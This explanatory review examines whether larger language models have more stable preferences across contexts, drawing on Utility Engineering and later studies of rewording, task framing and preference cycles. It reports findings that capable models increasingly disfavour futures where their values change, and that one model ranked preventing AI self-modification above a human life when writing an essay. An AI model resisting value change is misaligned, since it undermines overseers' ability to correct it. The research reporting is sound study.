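# Do larger and more heavily trained language models have more stable dispositions across contexts?

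## What a context-invariant disposition is and what counts as scale

A large language model's choices can depend on the context in which a question is asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of fifty. The model either saw only the question or made the choice as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. In the school essay task, its choices ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions, compared with none when it saw only the question.

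Does this kind of variation shrink as models get larger, train on more data or come from newer generations? The answer matters to developers because they test a model in a few situations and then release it into many others. It also bears on how similarly many copies of one model would act when running at the same time.

### The model and what it receives

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input text into a prediction. Small models have around a billion parameters, and large ones have hundreds of billions or more. Pretraining adjusts the parameters until the model predicts a huge body of text well. This produces a base model, which will continue a legal brief or an online argument in the same voice. Post-training adjusts the parameters further to turn the base model into an assistant with a particular character and rules.

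At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one. The sampling temperature controls how random that pick is. At temperature 1 the software picks in proportion to the model's probabilities, so a model that puts 55% on "A" and 45% on "B" answers "A" in about 55 runs out of 100. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely option, so the same model answers "A" in every run, which hides how close the two probabilities are. A change of wording that lowers the probability of "A" from 55% to 45% will then flip the answer in every run.

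Context means everything the model receives besides the question itself: its instructions, the earlier conversation, the task, any persona it has to play, and the apparent stakes. A copy is one running instance of the model, with the same weights as every other copy but its own context. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so two copies differ only through their contexts and random sampling. A disposition is a tendency to choose, refuse, act or describe oneself in a certain way, measured over many trials because one odd answer doesn't establish a tendency.

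### Repeating, rewording, changing the task

A model can be stable in one respect but not in another. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) distinguish these respects in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study of attitudes to risk. In their basic item, a model chooses between a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two, and a value well below 10 means the model is cautious.

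Researchers measure sampling stability, which psychologists would call test-retest reliability, by running the same prompt many times and looking at the spread of that figure. For rewording stability, they look at the spread when they swap the order of the options, change the answer format, or write "5 in 10 times" in place of "50% chance". For cross-task consistency, they change something of substance, such as the size of the stakes, who receives the payoff, or whether the choice is presented as an abstract bet or a realistic story. The border between rewording and a changed situation is blurry. For example, one of the additions that supposedly shouldn't affect a genuine preference is a note that a financial advisor will review the answer, but this might reasonably change a careful person's choice.

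OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was stable on some of these tests but not on others. Its certainty equivalent varied by about 0.03 tokens across repeats and hardly moved under rewording. But when the researchers replaced tokens with dollars and raised the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million, the model went from risk neutrality to accepting sure amounts about 8% below that average. The repeats and rewording alone would have suggested that it simply maximises expected value.

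Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, compare fifteen countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy, and counted how many of their tests showed a statistically significant shift. Changing the temperature produced a shift in 8 of 150 tests (5%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the task around the question in 22 of 60 (37%). Chance alone could yield about 5% at the threshold they used, so the temperature result is hard to distinguish from no effect. The gap between changing the task and the other two changes is large, although this model overstates it somewhat because it was the most context-sensitive of their open models.

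Coherence, or how well a model's choices fit together, is separate from context-invariance. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines coherent preferences as complete (for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z). Such preferences fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The paper's main finding is that larger models fit one better. But a model could have coherent preferences when writing an essay and the reverse preferences, equally coherent, when writing a Reddit post. A model could also prefer x to y, y to z and z to x in every context, which would make it context-invariant but incoherent. The paper also shows that one model's utilities can vary widely with its instructions. When told to answer as particular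 politicians, the model produced utilities for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump that correlated at only 0.13.

### When the answer ought to change

A disposition counts as context-invariant if it stays the same when the context changes in ways that give no good reason for a different answer. The Sanders–Trump difference is consistent with this definition because the instructions asked for it. Similarly, a model that explains lock-picking to a trainee locksmith should decline once the user mentions a neighbour's empty house, because the purpose of the request has changed. Mikaelson and colleagues make the same allowance for risk, noting that greater caution may suit larger stakes or a decision on another person's behalf. They still see a drawback, which is that the more a model's risk-taking varies with context, the less a controlled test predicts what it will do elsewhere.

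Applying this definition requires someone to judge which changes give a good reason. The school essay is hard to judge. The model's ranking of outcomes may really shift, or the model may be predicting what a school essay would argue and would act no differently if lives were at stake. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open, but note that the choices depend on context under either explanation.

The bare question isn't a neutral framing either. In their data, models responded to it with formal, heavily hedged reasoning, and in the fifty-outcome experiment, only the Reddit framing produced rankings that differed more from those of the other framings. Earlier work on model preferences mostly used this bare format.

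### Splitting an answer into average, shift and noise

Some arithmetic helps to keep the kinds of variation apart. Put the same set of questions to a model in several contexts, several times each, and score every answer as a number. Each answer is then the model's average for that question, plus a shift specific to the context, plus sampling noise. If the three parts vary independently, their variances add up, and the share of all variation that belongs to the stable averages is

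$$\text{invariant share} = \frac{\text{Var(average)}}{\text{Var(average)} + \text{Var(shift)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

The numbers below are invented. The last column gives the share that remains once enough repeated runs have averaged the noise away.

| Case | Var(average) | Var(shift) | Var(noise) | Invariant share | Share without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
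| Noise halves | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Noise halves, context shift doubles | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

In the bottom row, the variance due to context has doubled, but noise has fallen by a larger amount. The invariant share has therefore risen from its starting value of 0.60 to 0.63, so the model looks slightly steadier.

In a forced choice, a model must pick one of two described outcomes, A or B. Suppose an undecided model picks A half the time in each of two contexts, while a decisive model picks A 90% of the time in one context and 10% in the other. If A is scored as 1 and B as 0, the total variance is 0.25 for both models. All of the undecided model's variance is noise, while the decisive model's consists of 0.09 from noise and 0.16 from the change in context. A test that only repeats the prompt would rate the decisive model as much more stable, even though its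 usual answer reverses with the context.

The invariant share can also mislead, because it rises when the averages spread out. Doubling Var(average) in the top row to 1.20 raises the share to 0.75, although neither the context shift nor the noise has changed. A model that refuses every question has no variance to divide up. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of value surveys, handles this by marking the noise as undefined, rather than zero, wherever a model gives fewer than two valid answers, which keeps blanket refusal from counting as perfect stability.

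That study also measures noise and wording separately, with ten runs of one fixed wording and then thirty wordings at temperature 0. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, derive a three-way split much like the one above for right and wrong answers on standard benchmarks. But they ran each version of each question only once, so any noise between runs is counted in the part they attribute to the prompt, which they therefore call an upper bound. The error could be substantial in some settings. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), variation within a single model accounts for 10–34% of the variance in outputs, though such variation is probably highest in creative work.

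The split also rests on assumptions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which borrows its method from educational and psychological testing theory, requires all variants of a prompt to measure the same thing. If one variant gives the model a good reason to answer differently, the method counts that appropriate response as instability. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) designed their study to separate appropriate responses from instability. They gave thirteen small open models five personas and five equivalent versions of each part of the prompt, and treated responses to the persona as the target and responses to the equivalent versions as artifacts. On a substantial share of personality questions, the artifacts made up more than half of the variation the design could explain.

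A model's invariant share therefore depends on the set of contexts used to measure it. The same model would have different shares across contexts that differ only in typing errors and contexts that differ in the task.

### What "scale" refers to

Romanou and colleagues observe that people commonly assume this sensitivity will disappear in larger models, but that the assumption has only been weakly tested. Part of the trouble is that "scale" can mean parameter count, training data or computing power, and published comparisons often plot none of these.

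Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, mostly plot their results against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. This axis tracks capability, whatever produced it. Their models come from several developers and more than one generation of releases, including 72-billion-parameter models from both Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series and its later Qwen2.5 series. Those two models have the same number of parameters but sit at different "scales" if their MMLU scores differ. All the models are also chat models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

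Models of the same size can differ in stability. Romanou and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 on four kinds of meaning-preserving change. On average across the four kinds, the worst variant lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 4.2 for Llama 3.3. Parameter count can't explain this difference, though it is modest and rests on six benchmarks.

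Even within one family, comparisons between model sizes are complicated by distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the technical reports for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Magistral all identify distillation as the standard way to train the smaller models in a family. Developers have a strong incentive to use it, since DeepSeek reported an average benchmark score of 71.55 for a distilled model, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats the smaller GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models as distillations of the largest, and finds that the facts they can produce are approximately a subset of those the larger model can produce.

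If dispositions pass from teacher to student in the same way, a small model's stability partly reflects its teacher's, and measurements would understate the effect of size. They might equally overstate it if imitation copies the teacher's common answers and loses the rarer ones. Nobody can tell which error occurred by examining only the finished models.

Results from one model family may not carry over to another. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that even a random training signal can raise reasoning scores on Qwen models. The effect comes from Qwen's pretraining and is absent in Llama and OLMo. A chart comparing a small Qwen model with a large Llama model therefore reflects differences in training as well as size.

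A new generation of models changes size, data and post-training at once, and often the default settings too. Mikaelson and colleagues made the most orderly comparison. They ran fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in up to three sizes (nano, mini and full), which lets readers compare sizes within a generation and generations within a size. For this series they turned off reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. They left it at each provider's default for their separate panel of current frontier models, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

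Larger and newer models in the OpenAI series were mostly steadier, but Mikaelson and colleagues don't claim to know why. Steadiness might come automatically with size, or it might come from post-training. They also suggest that newer models may increasingly calculate the expected value of each bet, which gives the same result however the question is worded. Separating these explanations would require models that differ only in size, with the same data, the same post-training and no distillation from a larger model.

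## The finding that larger models' preferences fit a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that large models' answers to thousands of unrelated comparisons fit a single ranking, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. If each answer only echoed a different fragment of the training text, the answers shouldn't fit together this way. The paper first appeared in February 2025. A revised version for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later added a comparison with random answers and a list of limitations.

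In nearly all of the experiments, the model is given the same bare question, so the result is mainly about coherence. Only a few of the measurements and an appendix bear on whether the preferences stay the same across contexts.

### From forced choices to utilities

The experiments used 500 one-sentence outcomes, including a gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid impact and Japanese citizenship for a selection of AIs. Each prompt listed two of them as Option A and Option B, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer with only the letter. This forced-choice format doesn't let the model call the options equal or reject the question.

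The researchers asked about each pair 20 times at temperature 1, ten times in each order, and recorded the share of answers that favoured each outcome. If a model picks the kayak in nine of ten runs when it comes first and in seven of ten when it comes second, it prefers the kayak with probability 16/20, or 80%. A model that always answers "A" gets 50%, which counts as indifference.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to test in practice. Mazeika and colleagues tested 8,965 of them, or 7%, so each outcome appeared in about 36 comparisons on average. They first paired every outcome with two others to get a rough ranking. They then added pairs in batches of up to 500, favouring outcomes that were close together in the current ranking and had appeared in few comparisons, and recalculated the ranking after each batch.

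The ranking comes from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², in place of a single fixed number. Each choice then works as if the software drew one value from each of the two curves and picked the outcome with the higher value. The probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

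where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, let x have a mean of 1.0 and y a mean of 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is 0.6/1 = 0.6, and Φ(0.6) is about 73%. If both variances rise to 2, the fraction falls to 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the probability to about 62%. The gap between the means hasn't changed, but the preference looks weaker because there is more noise.

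The researchers fitted the utility model by adjusting 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities matched the observed ones as closely as possible. They then tested it on randomly chosen pairs of outcomes that they had left out of the fitting. Their main measure of coherence, utility model accuracy, is the share of these pairs in which the fitted utilities correctly predict the outcome that the language model usually picks.

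The formula has terms for each outcome's average utility and for noise, but none for a shift that depends on context. If a model's preference reversed between two contexts and a researcher pooled the answers, the model would look roughly indifferent. To detect the reversal, the researcher would have to fit the utilities separately in each context and compare them. Mazeika and colleagues did this only in the robustness checks described below and for some personas.

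### The trends with capability

The paper plots each property against a model's MMLU score. Its text refers to 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, but its appendix lists 33 for most experiments.

| Property | Measure | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Average share of answers that go to the favoured outcome | 0.87 |
| Cycles | Logarithm of the probability that three outcomes form a cycle | −0.79 |
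| Fit to a utility function | Accuracy on pairs kept out of the fitting | 0.76 |
| Expected-utility error, odds stated | Gap between a gamble's utility and the average utility of its outcomes | −0.87 |
| Expected-utility error, odds not stated | The same gap for uncertain events such as elections | −0.68 |
| Open-ended choices | Share that match the top-ranked option | 0.87 |
| Acceptance of changed values | Correlation between the size of a preference reversal and the utility of that future | −0.64 |

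These correlations are high but imprecise. With 23 independent models, a correlation of 0.76 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.89. The real uncertainty is larger, because most of the models belong to the Llama and Qwen families, and models in the same family share much of their data and training.

In the revised version, Mazeika and colleagues ran the same analysis on a simulated chooser that answers "A" or "B" at random. The fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of its held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Average decisiveness was 58.7% for the random chooser and 90.3% for GPT-4o. The random chooser's decisiveness is above 50% because twenty random answers rarely split exactly ten to ten, and whichever option gets more answers counts as the favourite.

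Decisiveness also partly reflects how models respond to rewording, because a model can score highly only if it picks the same outcome in both orders. The upward trend means that more capable models are less affected by option order and sampling noise combined, but the score doesn't separate the two effects.

The expected-utility tests measure whether a model values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0. The researchers had models compare such gambles with other outcomes, fitted a utility to each gamble, and measured how far that utility was from the average. The error was smaller in more capable models. This could partly reflect better arithmetic, since Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the expected value of a bet.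 Mazeika and colleagues therefore also tested events without stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The trend was weaker for these events but still clear, so arithmetic on stated odds is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A related test used 20 short scenarios in which one state leads to another with a given probability. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. More capable models tended to value a starting state more consistently with how they valued its likely outcomes (the correlation between MMLU score and the error in this match was −0.56). When the odds were unrealistic, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and showed no such trend. The models' valuations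 seem to draw on knowledge of how the world works, which larger models have more of.

In the open-ended test, the researchers asked each model questions such as which single painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire, and the model answered in its own words. The researchers also fitted utilities to the possible answers and checked how often the model named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

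This is the closest the paper comes to showing that stability across contexts rises with capability, because the format changes while the question stays much the same. The strength of the evidence is unclear. The paper doesn't give the number of options per question, so readers can't tell how many matches to expect by chance. Small models may also fail to match because they can't recall the museum's paintings, which would be a gap in knowledge rather than an unstable preference.

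Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to futures in which a model's own preference between two outcomes had flipped. They then correlated each future's utility with the size of the reversal, measured as the gap between the utilities of the two outcomes. A strongly negative correlation means that a model tends to rank a future lower the more its preferences would have changed. The correlation was more negative in more capable models, which the researchers describe as growing opposition to having one's values changed. They add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

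Noise could account for part of this trend. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, so a noisy model would look closer to neutral than it is. Suppose every model had a true score of −0.6, but 70% of the variance in both a small model's measured reversals and its measured utilities was noise. If the errors were independent, its measured score would be about −0.18.

The same caution applies to what the paper calls utility convergence, the finding that different models' utilities become more similar as capability rises. Less noise alone would make them look more alike. The reported correlation of −0.98 between MMLU and the spread of utilities also makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because each point combines a model with its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score, so adjacent points share most of their data. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data drives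 the convergence. Even if the convergence is real, it is agreement between models rather than stability within each model across contexts. Two models that agree when asked a question on its own could both answer it differently while writing an essay.

### Cycles, coin flips and noise

No utility function can represent a preference cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random within each of the three pairs gives eight equally likely sets of answers. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so a cycle appears 25% of the time.

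The rate of below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues report for the largest models is informative against that benchmark, but the exact figure is less certain. GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models in the paper's convergence chart, yet the revised version gives the base-10 logarithm of its cycle probability as −1.61, or about 2.5%. For the random chooser it gives −0.484, or about 33%, which is above the theoretical 25%. The paper explains neither number, and the appendix it cites for the calculation doesn't describe it. Even so, GPT-4o's rate is about a tenth of the 25% that coin flips would produce.

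A fixed ranking never produces cycles, so a model's preferences can have few cycles without reflecting values in any rich sense. A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet is perfectly decisive and transitive, and a utility function predicts all of its choices. Averaging over both option orders cancels the effect of rules about position, such as "always pick A", but not of rules about content, such as alphabetical order.

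GPT-4o prefers $10,000 to a car and a car to $1,000, and its valuations of gambles make some sense, so it clearly isn't ranking outcomes by something arbitrary like alphabetical order. But it could use a simple rule such as "pick whichever outcome people would usually call better". A larger model has learned more about the effects of a carbon tax or a rise in interest rates, so it could apply this rule more reliably than a small one. Its choices would then be more coherent without any change in how much its preferences affected its behaviour elsewhere.

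Cycles also can't distinguish a model without a ranking from one with a ranking and noisy answers. Suppose a model truly ranks x above y above z but gets each comparison right only with probability q, independently of the others. It produces one of the two cycles with probability q·q·(1−q) and the other with probability (1−q)·(1−q)·q. The sum is

$$P(\text{cycle}) = q(1-q)$$

At q = 0.5 this gives 25%, the same rate as the coin-flipper. At q = 0.9 it gives 9%, and at q = 0.99 about 1%. The rate can therefore fall from 25% to 1% across a series of models that all have the same ranking.

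Asking about each pair twenty times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a small model gives the answer that fits its ranking 60% of the time, the majority of twenty answers will still contradict the ranking for about 19% of pairs (counting half of the ties as contradictions). Cycles would then appear in about 15% of triads.

In an online discussion of the paper that Mazeika joined, one reader suggested that small models might represent the assistant's preferences from the start, and that the method simply works better on large models. Another reader replied that the paper's examination of the models' internals rules this out.

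That examination used linear probes. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict some other quantity. Mazeika and colleagues fitted probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the activations produced by its description. They compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the probe predicted the model's choices with accuracy close to chance. Accuracy improved with size until it approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

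The probes show that the activations of large models contain information about their rankings, but they don't settle whether small models also have clear rankings. The researchers trained and tested the probes on utilities fitted to each model's own answers. If a small model's answers are noisy, its probe would score poorly even if the model had a clear internal ranking. Larger models also have more activations for a probe to use. A fairer test might train probes on preferences that don't come from the small model's own answers, or check whether probes for unrelated properties improve just as fast with model size.

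Which explanation is right matters for context-invariance. If small models only answer noisily, the trend is largely that larger models answer more consistently when the same question is repeated, and their preferences may shift with context as much as those of smaller models. If rankings themselves form with scale, larger models at least have a ranking that could stay the same when the context changes.

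### The robustness appendix

The appendix tests whether the fitted utilities survive changes in how the researchers ask. They refitted the utilities under each variation and correlated the resulting means. The variations were:

- **Language:** English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax:** changes in capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors.
- **Framing:** different versions of the question, such as which option the model prefers or which it would select.
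- **Labels:** A and B, Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, 1 and 2, and several others.
- **Software logs:** the same question after a long coding task unrelated to it.

The researchers included randomly generated utilities as a baseline, to check that high correlations don't arise automatically. They describe the correlations between real variations as consistently high. In a separate check, changing the temperature left the mean utilities almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99.

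All of the correlation heatmaps are for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The appendix doesn't repeat these tests, in either version of the paper, on the range of models used to show the scale trends. Two models can't establish a trend, and these two are more alike than their names suggest. They come from the same developer and generation, and they rank first and sixth by MMLU score among the 21 models in the paper's convergence chart. Both did well on the tests, but we don't know whether a one-billion-parameter model would have. The paper shows that coherence rises with capability, but not that stability across languages, framings or preceding tasks does.

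Utilities can also correlate highly across contexts even when many choices reverse. Suppose, for example, that utilities have a variance of 1 across outcomes and that each context shifts the utility of each outcome independently, with a variance of 0.1. Utilities from two contexts will then correlate at 1/1.1, or 0.91, which looks very stable. Yet if two outcomes have average utilities 0.4 apart, the model's choice between them will differ between the two contexts about 30% of the time. The correlation is high mainly because outcomes with very different utilities, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak, keep the same order in every context. Choices between outcomes with similar utilities contribute little to the correlation, although a model's preferences are more likely to make a practical difference in those choices.

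Only the software-log variation substantially changes the context around the question. The model reads part of a codebase, a description of a bug and a proposed fix, then makes the usual forced choice. In one version of this test, the researchers revealed the task in ten stages and tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes. GPT-4o-mini's utilities drifted little, with fitted trend lines that had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

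This is evidence that a long, irrelevant text doesn't disturb the answers. But the question was still a bare questionnaire item, separate from the coding task. Models' rankings changed much more in the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, where the choice was part of the writing task.

### Indifference, good news and the default persona

Several readers argued that forcing a choice creates preferences that weren't there. A person made to choose between two odd hypotheticals might pick one despite thinking the question flawed, and the answer would have little to do with how they would act in real life. Others noted that in many comparisons the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did.

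Mazeika and colleagues address the point about order in an appendix. They argue that a model that picks "A" in both orders is expressing indifference in the only way the format allows. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B" when it had no clear preference. Across a wide range of models, treating these cases as 50–50 made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. They also report that order effects become rarer as models get larger.

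This is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4o has only a bias towards "A", but weaker evidence that its preferences are complete. A model that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,100 to the car, while a model that can't rank the two might answer "A" for both sums. Changing the sum by a factor of three is too large a step to distinguish these cases. The method also partly builds in completeness, since the model can't decline a comparison and the paper measures completeness by how decisive the answers are.

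A longer dispute concerned how models understand the question. The paper estimates what it calls exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal in value to one life in another. To do so, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers N of people in each country X:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

From such curves they concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. One critic reran the experiments with the released code and suspected that the models were comparing two pieces of good news, without understanding that one group would survive and the other would die. When the critic rewrote each option to say that the other group dies, the differences between nationalities and religions became much smaller for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

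Mazeika replied that the prompts intentionally asked about news relative to some assumed state of the world, and that prompts spelling out the deaths describe different states, so the utilities needn't match. The revised paper lists a similar limitation, that each model makes its own assumptions about the starting state. For instance, a model that believed cancer already had a cure would place little value on news of one. If Mazeika is right, the models had a good reason to answer the reworded prompts differently, and the change doesn't count against context-invariance. But then the original ten-to-one figure is a poor guide to whom GPT-4o would choose to save.

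The formula helps explain how exchange rates can move so much while overall rankings remain stable. If two countries have the same slope a, the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

With a slope of 0.2, a gap of 0.46 between the two values of b gives a ratio of ten to one, and a gap of 0.14 gives two to one. A shift of about 0.3 in a few utilities therefore changes the ratio fivefold, though it would barely affect a correlation across hundreds of outcomes. So the high correlations in the appendix are compatible with large changes in the trade-offs that the utilities imply.

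Mazeika accepted that a model doesn't have a single utility function. He mentioned further results in which the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering, and suggested that the values a model expresses depend on how much computation it can use on the question. This concession considerably weakens the case for treating the fitted utilities as a fixed property of a model, since many models now reason before answering.

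Another objection was that the experiments measure only the default assistant persona, the character that a model adopts when it has no other instructions. A model might choose differently with another persona, or after a long discussion of the topic with a thoughtful user. One reader noted that some versions of Claude had a reputation for quickly adopting whatever views the user seemed to hold.

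Mazeika answered that personas do change the utilities, as one would expect, but that the default persona's utilities are stable under rephrasing and long software logs. The paper's persona results support the first claim. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had little in common with Trump's but correlated at 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One set of weights can evidently produce many different rankings and give similar characters similar ones. Mazeika also agreed that models might adjust their values in response to users during a conversation, a point he said he hadn't considered before, but neither version of the paper tests this.

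Critics also objected that the paper described its open-ended test as utility maximisation. When a model says which painting it would save, no painting is actually at risk, and a capable model can probably tell a questionnaire from a real emergency. The critics wanted to see a model act consistently with its utilities in varied settings where its actions have consequences. Mazeika replied that what a language model says is effectively what it does, and that its views about hypothetical cases matter in their own right, as they would in a person who professed to hate everyone from some country. That justifies studying the answers, but it doesn't show whether the same ranking would guide a model that is writing code or managing someone's accounts.

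## Preference tests in which larger models do no better

A utility function fitted to a list of outcomes should still hold when one of them is improved, so a model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* on outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Even the best models often failed, and the largest model in a family wasn't always the most coherent.

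### Ladders of improving outcomes

The researchers picked outcomes with one property that could get better or worse by degrees. For each, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions, making a seven-tier ladder with the original at tier 4. One ladder on the *Incoherent Values?* website is built around "A human is happy for ten minutes". Tier 1 is faint contentment, and tier 7 is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed all three checks, which included recovering the exact order of the shuffled tiers.

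Each tier then competed against the same 30 unrelated statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. The models chose 20 times per pair at temperature 0, ten times in each option order. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves, and the share of curves that pass is the model's strict monotonicity. The researchers illustrate the rule with these two curves:

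| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The failing curve dips only once, by less than one answer in twenty. A bigger dip can indicate a preference cycle, in which a model prefers, for example, tier 4 to the alligator, the alligator to tier 5, and tier 5 to tier 4. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, failed the test comparing the happiness ladder with the alligator. Its curve fell from tier 3 to 4 and again from tier 6 to 7.

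The table below gives the main results. "Direct accuracy" is how often a model picks the better of two tiers from the same ladder, and "significant rise" is the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Reasoning | Direct accuracy | Strict monotonicity | Significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
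| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | off | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | off | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Strict monotonicity averaged 59.5% across all sixteen configurations. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4 in either mode. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

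In the GPT-5.4 family, direct accuracy rose with size, and the standard model was the best of the three at telling which version of an outcome is better. But when it chose between an outcome and an outside statement, its choices reflected that order less reliably than Mini's.

Most models got the general direction right. Ajayi and colleagues fitted each curve with the closest line that only rises or only falls, a method called isotonic regression, and the fit explained 93.2% of the variation on average. They also used the tier and the comparison statement to predict held-out choices. The predictions ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the tier labels. Both the 93.2% and 91.8% figures would be high even for a model that consistently preferred the worse outcomes. The trend test detects only increases, and it found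 one in 77.2% of curves.

### What a failed curve shows

A curve has six steps, and one fall at any of them fails it. If each step goes wrong independently with probability d, the pass rate is

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-d)^6$$

A pass rate of 59.5% then implies an error rate of only about 8% per step. Without reasoning, the implied error rates are roughly 20% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 10% for Mini and 14% for standard. The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them look smaller.

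Flat curves always pass. Some should, because no version of ten happy minutes should outweigh saving many lives. But a flat curve is little evidence of whether a model responds to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict monotonicity and notably flat curves. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% passed without a significant rise. Its lead over the other models may therefore be due in large part to nearly flat curves. Flatness can't explain Mini's lead over standard GPT-5.4, though, because the standard model had fewer significant rises and still failed more often.

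Temperature 0 is also a problem because identical prompts get nearly identical answers, so twenty trials contain little more information than two, one for each option order. Many win rates should fall close to 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means that the model's choice depends on which option comes first. A drop from 1 to 0.5 could come from a changed answer in only one order. Ajayi and colleagues describe most win rates as close to 0 or 1, which suggests that many drops are full reversals, but they don't break the drops down by size. Their trend test also treats the twenty answers as independent, so too many rises probably count as significant.

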